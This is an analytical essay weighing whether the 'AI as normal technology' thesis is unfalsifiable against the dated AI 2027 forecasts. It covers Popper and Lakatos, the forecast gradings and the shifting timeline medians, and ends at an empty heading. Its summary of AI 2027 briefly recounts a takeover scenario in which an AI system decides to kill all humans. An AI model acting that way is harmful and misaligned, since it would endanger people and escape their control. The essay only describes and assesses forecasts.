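# The charge that the AI-as-normal-technology thesis is unfalsifiable or a moving target

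## The thesis, its rival and what it means for a view to be falsifiable

AI as normal technology is the view that artificial intelligence will change society deeply but over decades, much as electricity and the internet did, and that people will stay in control of it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set it out in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University. Its best-known rival, *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, appeared the same month. It describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and far surpass humans within a few years.

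Forecasters who expect that kind of rapid change think the normal-technology thesis is false, but they also suspect that its defenders could hold on to it whatever happened. When AI systems improve, defenders can reply that they never doubted the improvement, only that it would quickly affect the world, and a single year's news seems unable to refute a claim about decades. Critics sometimes call the thesis unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against it, and sometimes a moving target, meaning that its content changes after the evidence arrives. These are different accusations, and both are hard to judge without a fairly exact idea of what Narayanan and Kapoor claimed.

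### What the thesis claims

"AI as Normal Technology" presents its thesis as a description, a prediction and a prescription. It describes present AI as a tool, and holds that treating it as a humanlike intelligence is neither accurate nor useful for understanding its effects. It predicts that large economic and social effects will take decades to arrive, and that people and organisations will keep control of AI without needing drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. It prescribes that they keep control, and that governments prepare for surprises by building resilience (the ability to absorb shocks and adapt) rather than by restricting who may have powerful AI.

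Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities, the things a system can do when someone tests it, will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so by "normal" they do not mean minor. They deny that capability quickly turns into effect, and their argument distinguishes four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation is building products with those methods. Adoption is a person, team or firm deciding to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption spreads, and for a disruptive technology it can require new structures in firms, new norms and new laws.

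Different factors limit the speed of each stage. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely let the cars practise at scale on public roads. Diffusion can be slower still. The economic historian Paul David found that for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, electric dynamos hardly showed in the productivity statistics. Electrifying a factory brought little benefit until its owner also rebuilt the layout around the production line, gave workers more autonomy and changed hiring and training.

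From this Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that both the benefits and the risks of AI arise mainly from deployment, when somebody puts a capability to use, and not from development. They add that their argument for slow effects holds even if methods improve arbitrarily fast. This understandably annoys their opponents, because it rules in advance that the evidence they find most striking, the rapid improvement of the models, has little bearing on the question. But it also commits Narayanan and Kapoor to predicting slow effects even when progress is fast. If methods leap ahead and the economy then changes abruptly, they are wrong, and they cannot excuse the error by saying that they didn't expect the leap.

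The Knight Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, describes its picture as the median outcome and attaches no probabilities to it, though it reports an attempt to make predictions that would show whether AI is behaving like normal technology. The follow-up of September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, instead locates the core of the thesis in a causal framework, the long chain between capability and impact, "not any of the specific impacts that it might or might not have". It calls this claim very weak and says that many readers see it as "almost tautological".

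A tautology is true whatever happens, so a hostile reader could take the remark as an admission that the thesis is unfalsifiable. I don't think the text supports that reading, because the authors also say their view contradicts the superintelligence worldview, and a real tautology would contradict no coherent rival. They seem to mean that many readers find the framework obvious. Still, a framework is harder to prove wrong than a list of impacts, so the critics' suspicion is understandable when the emphasis shifts from the impacts to the framework.

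### The rival scenario

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that trains its AI systems above all to speed up AI research. Its measure of the effect is a progress multiplier. OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, meaning that a week of work with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it. Better systems then do more of the research that produces better systems, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that codes better than any human, and the multiplier is about 4. By September it is about 50, and in December the company has a superintelligence, much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In one, according to Inference Magazine's review of the scenario, the AI system decides to kill all humans. In the other, the government slows the research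 and puts more resources into alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *AI 2027* gives predictive accuracy as its aim and says that concrete predictions would let people judge years later who had been right. A note added to the page in July 2025 moves the authors' median forecast for the superhuman coder a year and a half later, and one added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, with medians somewhat later.

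The political scientist Henry Farrell, who sides with neither camp, writes in *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025) that the two disagree about speed and about whether superintelligent machines will have agendas of their own. Both disputes rest on a disagreement about where the obstacles are. *AI 2027* argues that automated research speeds up everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that recursive self-improvement may be possible, but they think the limits that matter lie outside the AI system, in the difficulty of building and deploying it, so a better technical design would not remove them.

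### What it takes to refute a theory

The idea of falsifiability comes from the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994), who wanted a test to separate science from other kinds of thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the test is whether a theory is incompatible with some possible observation. The law of conservation of energy passes because a perpetual motion machine would contradict it. Popper gave a theory credit for surviving a risky prediction, one that might well have failed, but gave little weight to ordinary confirmations, which anybody can find for almost any theory.

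Popper also described two ways a theory can fall short of falsifiability, and critics of the normal-technology thesis borrow both. He thought psychoanalysis could accommodate any conceivable human behaviour and therefore predicted none. Marxism had started with real predictions, but when they failed, its followers added assumptions to make the theory fit the facts. As a safeguard, Popper held that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand".

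The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum accused Popper, who had called psychoanalysis unfalsifiable, of not having read Freud properly. He pointed to a passage in which Freud said that finding phobias in people whose sexual life was normal would refute his theory of anxiety neuroses. A critic who calls a view unfalsifiable may thus have missed the place where its author said what would refute it, so anyone who makes the charge against Narayanan and Kapoor has to check it against what they wrote.

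Popper argued that most scientific predictions are conditional, of the form "if X happens, then Y will." He thought unconditional prophecies about the long-run course of society were impossible, because that course depends on knowledge nobody has yet. By this standard, a thesis can be falsifiable without giving dates. "If AI methods leap ahead, the economy will still change gradually" is a conditional prediction, and it rules out a leap in methods followed by a sudden economic transformation.

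Dates and details do make a forecast's errors easy to see. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, while a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to examine even if any particular one is unlikely. *AI 2027* openly accepts that tradeoff. The normal-technology thesis mostly does not, and the critics are right that this makes it harder to score, but that does not make it impossible to refute.

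Refutation is also messier than the perpetual-motion example suggests, because a theory seldom implies an observation by itself. Suppose a theory H and other assumptions A together imply an observation O. If O does not occur, H and A cannot both be true, but we cannot tell by logic alone whether to give up H or A. This is the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine.

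Newton's theory of gravitation met the problem with both Uranus and Mercury. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, the astronomers Adams and Leverrier kept Newton's laws and dropped the assumption that no unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where such a planet would have to be, and Galle found Neptune there. Mercury's orbit also conflicted with Newton's laws, unless some other sizable body was disturbing it. There seems to be no such body, but astronomers kept Newton's theory for decades, until Einstein's came along. When the mismatches were first found, the two cases were logically alike, because supposing an unseen body could save the theory in either one.

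The philosopher Imre Lakatos built his account of science on such cases. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, argued that a refutation alone does not justify discarding a theory, since every theory has counterexamples from the start. Scientists test many theories at once, and nature can only, in his phrase, "shout INCONSISTENT". He proposed judging a series of theories over time, which he called a research programme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that a programme has a hard core of central claims that its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails.

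Adjusting the belt is therefore not a fault in itself. Lakatos called a programme progressive if each new version predicts something the old one did not, and some of those new predictions come true. If the new versions predict nothing new, or their new predictions keep failing, the programme is degenerating. The proposal of an extra planet near Uranus was progressive because it predicted where Galle would find one. A programme gets no credit for predicting what its rivals and conventional wisdom also predict. A degenerating programme may later recover.

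Both views of AI fit this pattern, at least roughly. The hard core of the normal-technology thesis is that AI's effects pass through slow human institutions. Supporting assumptions determine which measurements count as evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam. That would count against the thesis only if such exams measured the ability to practise law, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that they mostly reward the recall of memorised information, which language models are good at. The hard core of *AI 2027* is that automated research compounds. *AI 2027* bases its dates partly on extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, and acknowledges high uncertainty about the length that would indicate a superhuman coder. If AI systems reached the expected length and human engineers were still indispensable, a revised forecast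 could require longer tasks and keep the core.

The rule about credit matters too, because the two views overlap in the short run. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the AI assistants of mid-2025 struggle to find widespread use, and in late 2026 bureaucracy still slows the American defence department's use of AI. Slow uptake in those years was no special success for Narayanan and Kapoor, because *AI 2027* also predicted it.

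### Three complaints that sound like one

People who call the thesis unfalsifiable or a moving target may have any of three complaints in mind, and different evidence bears on each.

One charge is that the thesis rules nothing out. Taken literally, this is wrong. The Knight Institute essay calls sudden, sweeping economic impacts implausible, and it predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interest. A subtler version of the charge is stronger. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* stresses that human and political choices make radically different futures possible, including the one in *AI 2027*. If AI did remake the economy in three years, a defender could blame those choices rather than the thesis. That defence would be fair only if someone had specified beforehand which choices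 would lead to that outcome.

A claim that change will take decades can be refuted in any year by fast change, although confirming it takes decades. I therefore think the complaint that the thesis rules out nothing until the far future is half wrong. The real weakness is the lack of intermediate benchmarks. Without them, nobody can tell how much change after three or five years would be too much for the thesis to be right, and both sides could claim success after a partial but rapid transformation.

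The remaining complaint is that the thesis's wording changes after the evidence arrives. Only a comparison of dated texts can support this, and not every difference between them is suspicious. A clarification is harmless if the thesis still rules out the same outcomes. An open revision can also be respectable. When *AI 2027* moved its median later, it replaced one checkable number with another and dated the change. A revision is objectionable when it permits what the old wording ruled out without acknowledging that the old wording was in trouble. This complaint is also in tension with the logical complaint that the thesis rules nothing out, since a claim of that kind would never need rewording.

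None of the three applies to the prescription. "We should treat AI as a tool and stay in control of it" can be wise or foolish, but it can't be true or false in the way a prediction can. It does rest on factual premises, such as the premise that control needs no technical breakthrough, and the advice would lose much of its support if those turned out to be false. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their view is "as much a prescription as a prediction", and someone who has lost an argument about the prediction can always switch to defending the advice. A test therefore has to specify whether it addresses the description or the prediction, and keep to that choice.

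That leaves four questions to put to every case:

1. What did Narayanan and Kapoor say before the evidence arrived, in a text with a date on it?
2. How precisely did they say it? Could two people who disagree about AI agree on whether the thing had happened?
3. What has happened by late 2026?
4. Did the authors then reword the claim, and if they did, does the new version rule out as much as the old one?

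## The request for dates, and what the authors answered

In 2025 forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the research group that produced *AI 2027*, asked Narayanan and Kapoor more than once when AI would transform the world, but didn't get a date. Scott Alexander and his colleagues complained about this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the project's reply to the Knight Institute essay. They had wanted an estimate of the form "X% probability of transformative AI by Y date", and they guessed at one when they couldn't get it.

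Alexander and his colleagues based their guess on an analogy from Narayanan and Kapoor, who describe a world in which AI is far more advanced than today's and say they do not know what comes after it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that someone living at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. Alexander and his colleagues noted that industrialisation and electrification lie some 50 to 100 years apart, depending on where one puts the start and the peak of each, and took this as the length of time Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. They said this was only a guess, and that the true answer might be 25 years or 200.

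The analogy doesn't support a numerical estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor used it to explain why they don't look further ahead, not to say how many years their view covers. Still, nobody would have had to infer a number from it if the essay had given one.

The request had a practical purpose, because how much to prepare for a crisis depends a good deal on how far off it is, and "decades" is too vague to determine that. Alexander and his colleagues expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, but here they try to reason from their opponents' premises and ask what people should do now about a crisis that is 25, 50, 100 or 200 years off. They answer that people should start preparing, and point to antibiotic resistance and the American federal debt as problems that an earlier generation left to grow.

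Narayanan and Kapoor had explained in April why they withhold probabilities. They think a probability should rest on either a reference class of similar past events, as when an insurer counts car accidents, or a precise model, as in poker. They think we have neither for an AI catastrophe, so the published estimates are personal judgments that differ by orders of magnitude. The AI Futures Project objects that the same is true of nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as a risk one can sensibly put a number on. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less and another quarter at 40% or more. People give estimates anyway, because they have to make decisions. The AI Futures Project recalls that in early March 2020, people who trusted base rates doubted that the new coronavirus would become a disaster, while people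 who looked at the growth curve worried, and were right to, though they had no proven model either.

That dispute is about catastrophe, though, and the missing date is about speed, for which Narayanan and Kapoor do have a reference class. They rely heavily on the examples of electricity, computers and the internet, which each took several decades to spread through the economy, and they say we should expect the same of AI. By their own standard, this is enough for a rough inductive estimate. They could have said how likely they thought AI was to take less than ten years, or less than twenty. Their general case against giving probabilities about AI is weakest on speed, where their thesis is most specific.

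The April essay also contains a passage that invites the charge of a moving target. One definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a single system that can do all economically valuable tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that "the goalpost of AGI will continually move further away", because automation makes the tasks it takes over cheap, and people then turn to work that machines can't yet do. A critic can fairly say that on this account nobody will ever announce that AGI has arrived. But the explanation can be tested, because it requires that people who lose tasks to AI find other tasks that somebody will pay for. If they stop finding them, the list of valuable human work will shrink to nothing and the goalpost will stop moving.

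It is also unclear what would make the thesis right. In 2026 the newsletter Second Thoughts reviewed the dispute and listed some things that would bear out the normal-technology view: AI's benchmark results fail to carry over to messier settings, adoption meets delays, and trial and error in the real world keeps AI from becoming radically superhuman. A reader objected that all of this could come true without AI being a normal technology. Someone can accept the prediction of slow change but reject the label "normal" because they think the change itself is unlike any before it, and no date would settle that disagreement.

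At its strongest, the charge is roughly that no one could check a later defense of the thesis against anything Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025, because they never wrote down how much change by, say, 2032 would be too much. Suppose that by then AI has taken over a third of office work. A defender might honestly call that gradual, since two thirds remain. If AI had taken over two thirds, the defender might just as honestly say that governments and firms had chosen to hurry, and that the thesis always allowed for choice.

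### The answer of September 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the *AI 2027* authors often ask them what the world will look like in 2027. They answer that it will look pretty much like 2025. The questioners then press them about 2035, 2045, or whatever year they would accept as the year of transformation, and consider it a defect that the framework offers no scenario for it. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to provide one, saying that writing such scenarios is meaningful only within the other side's worldview and that they are concrete where they think they can be.

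The first of those answers is a dated prediction, though people arguing about the missing ones tend to overlook it. It conflicts with *AI 2027*, in which a company has superintelligence by December 2027. It is also vague. Two people who disagree about AI could agree on whether unemployment had doubled, but they could still argue about whether most other changes fit "pretty much like". As of late 2026, the year it covers hasn't begun.

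They stop there because they think social effects are much harder to foresee than technical ones, and they can point to Kokotajlo's own record. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, whose technical predictions Narayanan and Kapoor call eerily accurate. Its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo conceded in a recorded discussion with one of them. He confirmed in a comment at Second Thoughts that his remark about AI propaganda being less effective than feared was about the 2021 scenario. This concession bears more directly on testability than anything else from the debates between the two camps, and it helps both sides. It supports the claim that nobody can forecast AI's social effects several years out, but it also shows why dated scenarios are useful, since Kokotajlo could concede the error only because he had written the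 prediction down.

Narayanan and Kapoor had another, better objection to dates. Forecasters need an event that everyone will recognise when it happens, so they usually define it narrowly. The Knight Institute essay gives the example of a Metaculus question on when machines will reach parity with human intelligence. The question defines parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, and forecasters gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a result would be weak evidence of whether AI could replace a physicist, let alone of how it would affect the economy, which makes a precise date for it of little use. They suspect that we might not recognise the events that matter even after they had happened.

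This answers the demand for scenarios fairly well, but not the demand for a probability, which Alexander and his colleagues had put in writing. Someone can decline to describe 2035 and still say how likely they think it is that AI will have doubled the growth rate by then. The outcome could be checked against official statistics, which measure economic growth rather than AI's performance on exams.

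A probability would not have let a single outcome refute the thesis either. Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor had given a 10% chance of a transformed economy by 2035, *AI 2027* had given 60%, and the transformation happened. That would not have proved Narayanan and Kapoor wrong, since events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. But the event would have been six times as probable on one view as on the other, and an onlooker could have used this likelihood ratio to decide how far to shift towards *AI 2027*. Without numbers, the onlooker has to guess the size of the shift, much as Alexander's group had to guess with its 50 to 100 years.

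The most troublesome part of the September reply is the concession that human choices could still bring about a future like *AI 2027*, because a defender could cite it to protect the thesis if fast change arrives.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. This should be welcome to a critic, because a serious failure in one part of the thesis would then undermine the rest. But elsewhere in the same guide, they say that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, and that a reader can coherently accept one set without the other. These two claims are hard to reconcile. If the arguments are separable, AI could diffuse slowly and still escape human control, which would make the thesis half wrong. And because they don't tie the core of the thesis to any particular impact, it isn't obvious which failure would refute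 the whole. The clearest candidate is in a footnote, where they say that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. This is an observable condition, though it doesn't come with a date.

### April and September compared

In a note to readers at the end of the April essay's introduction, Narayanan and Kapoor write that their goal is to state a worldview, not to defend a proposition. They add that they haven't tried to answer possible counterarguments point by point, since that would have made the paper several times longer. The note came before the critics did, so it can't have been a response to them, though a suspicious reader will take "worldview" as a way of avoiding tests. But their definition of a worldview includes predictions, along with assumptions, vocabulary and ways of interpreting evidence, and shortly before the note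 they say they have tried to make predictions that would show whether AI was behaving like normal technology.

This definition still creates a problem, because if ways of interpreting evidence are part of the view, each camp judges the evidence by its own standards. Narayanan and Kapoor complained about this in September. They said the camps disagree even about how fast people are adopting AI now, which anyone can in principle measure, and that each side grows more certain as more data comes in. Their criticism of the debate also applies to their own side.

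| | Knight Institute essay, April 2025 | *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | A worldview, predictions included | A causal framework; "a very weak claim" |
| Speed | Large effects take decades | Effects are slow and gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly |
| Particular outcomes | Some offered as signs of whether AI behaves normally | Outside the core of the thesis |
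| Admitted ways of failing | The authors cannot be certain; they describe a median outcome | Probably wrong wholesale if wrong; likelier to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement |

The core of the thesis is weaker in the September version than in the April text, because it no longer rules out a short timeline. Someone could accept the restated core in full, believing that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, that a long chain of causes separates a new capability from its effects on society, and that this gives people many chances to intervene. She could also believe that the whole chain will take four years. Narayanan and Kapoor write in September that anyone who shares their causal understanding subscribes to the thesis, which would include her. The April text would exclude her, because she expects in four years what they expect over decades.

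But the same September guide still says that the framework predicts slow timelines, because effects will be gradual however fast the capabilities move. This repeats the April claim and excludes her four-year chain. However, the slow pace, which in April was part of what the thesis asserted, in September follows from the thesis together with some beliefs about how long each link in the chain takes. In Lakatos's terms, the authors moved it from the hard core into the protective belt, where it is easier to give up.

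Although Narayanan and Kapoor say the framework may seem almost tautological to people who already share it, the AI Futures Project had already disputed it. Alexander and his colleagues accept that some industries will adopt AI slowly, but deny that this matters much inside the AI companies, which face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and already use their latest models. They argue that once those companies have superintelligence, it can help them overcome the obstacles elsewhere, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. The framework is not a tautology, because its claim that the important limits lie outside the AI system could be false.

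Nothing between April and September 2025 had contradicted the stronger wording, so evidence did not push Narayanan and Kapoor into the weaker one. The event they discuss at length, OpenAI's release of GPT-5, had disappointed many people and moved some of them towards the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor told these new sympathisers that a single release was no reason to change their minds, which authors retreating from a claim don't usually do. The September text is therefore a clarification of the framework that also loosened the prediction, not a moving target.

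By loosening the thesis, Narayanan and Kapoor also made it harder to confirm, because a very weak claim gains little support from surviving a test. If the thesis is only that effects pass through deployment, a year of slow adoption does almost nothing to confirm it. Nor does slow adoption support the stronger claims they make in the same guide, such as that keeping control of AI without solving alignment doesn't seem particularly hard.

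### How the dated forecast scored

*AI 2027* says in its introduction that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague", and it offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Its own predictions were specific enough to grade, and its authors graded them in February 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They scored each quantitative prediction by the pace of progress, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's schedule and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. They put the overall pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's.

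In the scenario, about 21 months pass between April 2025 and the start of 2027, when AI takes over coding and the rapid climb to superintelligence begins. At 65% of that pace, the 21 months become 32, so the climb starts in late 2027 and ends in mid-2029. The forecasters then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The individual scores varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Its valuation was $500 billion in October 2025, a level the scenario had predicted for June. The scenario also predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Grouping the predictions by category gives an average of between 58% and 66%, while treating them individually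 gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters preferred the lower, grouped figure because seven of the fifteen individual predictions concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule.

Even a numerical forecast can be ambiguous about what it predicted. The AI evaluation organisation METR measures the length of coding task, in human working time, that a system can complete at a given success rate. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the *AI 2027* team's model, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve the team published, which contained an error. The prediction was therefore either almost perfect or about 50% too fast, depending on which trajectory counts as the forecast. The AI Futures Project rightly reported both numbers, but someone who had seen only the published graph in April 2025 could fairly have judged the forecast by the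 0.66 figure.

The team graded the scenario again in August 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70 to 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% as his working figure. The two gradings cover different predictions, so the rise from 65% to 75% can't be read simply as reality speeding up. The new grading leaves out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of which had been a conspicuous miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025, most of which had done well. The net effect of these changes isn't clear from the headline figure.

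*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also contains a small example of what critics accuse the normal-technology camp of doing. The worst error was a prediction about how prominent AI would be in the public mind, which the authors had tied to a particular survey. The survey showed no change. They now wonder whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI does seem much more prominent than a year before. They may well be right, but they doubted the measure only after it contradicted their prediction, and Narayanan and Kapoor would be doing the same if they explained away a burst of growth. The difference is that the forecasters left the failed prediction in the record, where readers can see it.

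#### The 17% figure

A much lower figure circulated in 2026. The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that the most important part of *AI 2027* is uplift, the extent to which AI speeds up its own development, and that by the authors' own estimate it was only 17% of what they had predicted. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments, and the newsletter corrected the article.

The number measures pace, and most of the shortfall comes from the starting point. Suppose, using invented figures, that the scenario has uplift rising from 1.2 in April to 1.4 in December, but the authors later learn that the true April value was 1.0. If uplift then rises by the predicted 0.2, it reaches 1.2 in December, which is where the scenario began, so the grading shows no progress even though the rise was on schedule. Something like this happened. The AI Futures Project told a reader that the scenario was written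 before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, and that the forecasters' estimate for early 2025 was too high. Lifland described the figure as a pace "17% slower" than predicted. He presumably meant 17% of the predicted pace, because he was explaining why the score was so low, and a pace only 17% slower would have been one of the better scores.

That defends the slope of the forecast, but its level is still wrong. The whole scenario also depends on uplift, the quantity its authors can measure least well. Lifland acknowledges that nobody observes uplift directly and that the number is an educated guess.

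#### What the grades leave untested

*AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 concerned revenue, computing power, benchmarks and the first clumsy AI agents. Narayanan and Kapoor have no reason to dispute most of them, since their view allows capabilities to improve quickly. A commenter at Second Thoughts described the scenario as two stories, an ordinary one until early 2027 and then an enormous jump, and pointed out that the first coming true doesn't imply the second. The grading method has the same limit. The forecasters wait to see whether events are on the scenario's track, then move their dates earlier or later to match. A slow year therefore changes their timing but not the mechanism they propose. They do say that events could instead go in an entirely different direction, but a single figure for pace can't show when that has happened.

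A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* wrote that it grades benchmarks and revenue rigorously, but that the AI 2027 scenario's claims about alignment remain "essentially unfalsifiable" because nobody can mark a model as aligned or misaligned until something goes wrong.

The dates in *AI 2027* at least allowed outside critics to check its projection. Late in 2026 Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the original projection with data from inside OpenAI on real research work. He argues that the length of task OpenAI's systems could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than the projection requires, and that the gap is widening. It is debatable whether OpenAI's internal work or METR's test tasks are the better measure. Nobody could make an equally specific comparison with the normal-technology thesis,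 because it contains no projected curve.

### Medians that moved

The forecasters' expected dates have moved several times, and press reports made the movement look larger than it was. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complains that newspapers, including the *Guardian*, compared its old most likely year with a new median. A median is the date by which the forecasters think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median, so the comparison shows a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed.

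The milestones also differ. The forecasters define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The automated coder is a lower bar, reached when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The superhuman coder of the original scenario is similar but somewhat stronger. The table gives two authors' medians for AGI and the automated coder. The automated-coder figures for April 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The April AGI figures are the January figures minus the shift of about a year and a half that the update reports.

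| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Lifland, automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

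Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which both camps co-wrote, gives matching figures up to late 2025 and adds that Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved his date from 2031 to 2033. In August 2026 the forecasters reported little change, with dates slightly earlier than in April. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi reports that the dates moved earlier again late in the year. He puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and presents this as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project, implying that the group now puts it at 50% or more.

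Is this a moving target? A forecast that slips a year with every year that passes can never fail, and for part of 2025 the suspicion was reasonable. In the nine months to January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI receded by about two and a half years. But a date that slides in order to escape refutation slides only one way, and his has gone both ways. It stood at 2027 from late 2022 until early 2025 while the year came closer, moved later as progress disappointed him, and moved earlier again when coding systems improved faster than he expected. The forecasters also published each change with a date, and usually with a reason, so a reader can still hold them to the original. (Their older history is less tidy. Kokotajlo's entry for November 2020 is about a "point of no return" and one for 2023 about automating remote jobs, and the group's graph treats both as forecasts of AGI.)

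Some of the reasons deserve more suspicion than the dates do. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his threshold for an automated coder because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had thought a system must handle tasks that take a human three years, at 80% reliability, and he cut that to one year. Changing the definition of a milestone along with the estimate of speed makes a forecast hard for outsiders to follow. But this change brought the predicted date nearer, so his forecast could fail sooner, which is the opposite of what someone protecting a theory would do.

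By August, Lifland and colleagues had conceded that it is unclear what task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. They now give most weight to coding uplift. The simplest version of the new method assumes that uplift minus 1, the extra speed that AI gives a programmer, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the extra speed doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

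The result is sensitive to the first of those inputs, present uplift. Kokotajlo takes 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound, and an internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4. With everything else unchanged, the formula gives the spring of 2030 for 1.04 and the autumn of 2027 for 4. Good measurements in 2027 showing uplift still near 1.2 would count against the forecast, because they would rule out the spring of 2028. But for now nobody can measure uplift well, and disagreement about its present value moves the date by two and a half years.

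In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also made all the group's forecasts conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, the group hadn't settled whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of the authors had been assuming they didn't. The group edited the older materials to match the update. A delay caused by governments will no longer count against the forecasts.

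Narayanan and Kapoor, on the other side of the debate, claimed the same exemption for human choice in September 2025. The forecasters' version is easier to check because they specified the choice, a government-ordered slowdown, and an outsider can usually tell whether that has happened. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that choices could bring about the scenario in *AI 2027* but didn't say which ones.

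## GPT-5 and whether a new model can count as evidence

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers not to count new AI models as evidence against their thesis. Interest in the thesis had surged after OpenAI's disappointing release of GPT-5 that August. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls this surge strange, because their case for slow effects never depended on capabilities stalling. By the same reasoning, they write, "a new breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't cause you to be more skeptical" of their views.

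A critic can easily read this as immunity to evidence, since a bad model doesn't support the thesis and a great one doesn't weaken it. The rule especially frustrates forecasters with short timelines, because in their account better models lead to everything else.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that they committed to the rule in April, before GPT-5 came out, and that their argument already allows for arbitrarily fast progress in AI methods, so such progress can't count against it. It would have been inconsistent for them to welcome converts who came because progress looked slow. They had also complained earlier that opinion on whether larger models would keep improving had swung on almost no new information.

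They still drew a lesson from GPT-5, which they saw as part of a shift among AI companies from building models to building products. GPT-5 automatically switches between quick answers and slower "thinking" models. Almost a year after the thinking models were released, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users had been using them on a given day. GPT-5 raised that use dramatically, so on this reading it was a success. They took the wider shift as a sign that companies were reluctantly accepting how much work adoption takes.

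This is consistent with their framework, in which news about deployment counts as evidence but news about capability doesn't. It is also a little convenient, since the release's design could help the thesis but its capabilities couldn't. In fairness to the critics, some product news should be able to count against the thesis. For example, a company might sell a bare model without helping customers use it, and large firms might still reorganise their work around it within months.

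### How far one release should move a reader

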